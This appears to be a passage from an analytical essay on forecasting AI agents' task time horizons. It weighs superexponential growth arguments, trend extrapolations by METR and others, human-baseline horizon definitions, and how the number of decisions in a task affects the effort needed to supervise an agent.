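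*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* gives two common reasons to expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, even without AI speeding up AI research. First, an exponential never reaches infinity, so growth can't stay exponential if a superintelligence with an infinite horizon arrives at some finite date. Second, the gap in difficulty may be larger between short tasks than between long ones, so that going from one month to two is easier than going from one hour to two.

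The first reason concerns only the end point, so it can't be used to predict when growth speeds up. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. If each takes 5% less, that happens after 140 months. METR's note reports the same sensitivity in the forecasting model of AI Futures, a group that publishes AI timelines. Changing only the parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The second reason is a claim about how difficulty grows with human time, and METR's suite has only five tasks of eight hours or more with measured human times, too few to test it.

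### Forecasts that need no step count

Many forecasts avoid these problems by extending the trend in horizons without asking what causes it. Kwa and colleagues (2025) did this and estimated that the horizon would reach one month around mid-2029, or as early as 2027 if the faster recent trend continued. The horizons they extrapolate already include any constant error in r.

Several later forecasts work the same way. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) estimates that horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and says this suggests general AI within a median of three years. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending, an argument based on money rather than steps. In January, Cotra stated her 2026 software forecasts directly in horizons, and by March she found them much too conservative.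 She had misjudged the pace of progress, an error that a better count of decisions would not have prevented.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate drops to that of the human baseliners, instead of to a fixed 50%. By this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8, and models are forecast to match people at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. The forecast needs no step count, but it depends heavily on the human curve, which plots people's success rate against task length. If that curve is 70% as steep as the model's, doubling the model's 50% horizon makes the task length at which the two curves cross ten times longer. Kwa and colleagues also have doubts about the human curve.

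A direct forecast predicts only when agents will complete half of the tasks of a given length that resemble METR's. Predicting when research will be automated requires another argument, and METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take a person longer.

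Ho calls it absurd to take the opposite shortcut and conclude that an AI that can do every one-second task could do every job, because every job consists of seconds. He argues that splitting a job makes the pieces depend on one another's context and makes it hard to tell which piece caused a failure. Each split therefore adds decisions that were not in the original task and are not counted in the human completion time.

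The effort needed to supervise an agent also depends on the number of decisions in its task. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a constant hazard rate does work that would take a person 40 hours. It makes about 1.7 fatal mistakes on average. To find them, a supervisor has 1,200 decisions to search if people make one error-prone decision every two minutes in this work, but only 120 if they make one every 20 minutes.
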